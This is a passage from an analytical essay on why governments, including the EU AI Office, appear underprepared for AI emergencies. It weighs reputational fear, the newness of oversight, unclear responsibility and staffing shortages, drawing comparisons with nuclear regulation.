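None of the public plans, rules and statements described here cites fear of alarming people or harming the industry's reputation as a reason to reject a measure. This is only weak evidence that officials have no such fear. The Japanese regulator's letter about public anxiety took almost six years to become public, and did so only after a disaster. AI oversight bodies are young, so a comparable letter, if one exists, could still be unpublished.

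A plan may be missing even though nobody refused to make one. In the nuclear cases, somebody proposed a measure and officials argued against it. A country in the bottom tier of the World Internet Conference review may never have had such a debate.

The American decision to stop publishing test results looks more like a refusal, although it concerns disclosure rather than preparedness. The government may have wanted to protect its AI industry's reputation, feared giving attackers useful information, or distrusted the centre's judgement. It is unclear from the decision alone which of these motives applied, but documents showing who asked for the change, and why, would help.

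Some of the preparation is missing because AI oversight is new. The EU's code dates only from July 2025, and the Commission published its template for reporting serious incidents that November. American regulators had far longer to plan for reactor accidents before Three Mile Island. Officials also can't easily rehearse for an AI accident while they are still deciding what counts as one, as the RubyGems case shows. This excuse will become less convincing as incidents accumulate.

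Unclear responsibility is also a plausible cause. If an agent developed in California misbehaves on a German website, the company, two governments and the Commission may each expect another to act first. But according to the World Internet Conference, more than half of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for coordinating agencies or designating a regulator. Many governments have therefore decided who is generally in charge of AI without making equally firm arrangements for an emergency.

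The evidence for a lack of staff is stronger, at least in Brussels. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. In August 2026, when the new powers took effect, The Next Web reported that the unit exercising them had 36 people. The drafters had also complained that the office's staff were always working to meet urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to watch where the technology was heading.

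That makes it harder to use one of the code's more useful provisions, which requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. Zhang and colleagues see this as a way for authorities to plan their response in advance, since the AI Office in effect receives early notice of which emergencies to prepare for. But an overworked staff may file the estimates without using them to plan.

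The comparison between countries also gives some support to the explanation that governments lack resources. The 13 high-income countries in the review were better prepared overall than the 11 others. If protecting an AI industry were the main obstacle, we might expect the opposite, since several of the richest countries have the most valuable AI companies. But rich governments also tend to publish more documents, which counts in their favor under the review's method, and the sample included only three countries from the lower-income groups. The review is better evidence of which governments have visible arrangements than of why the others do not.
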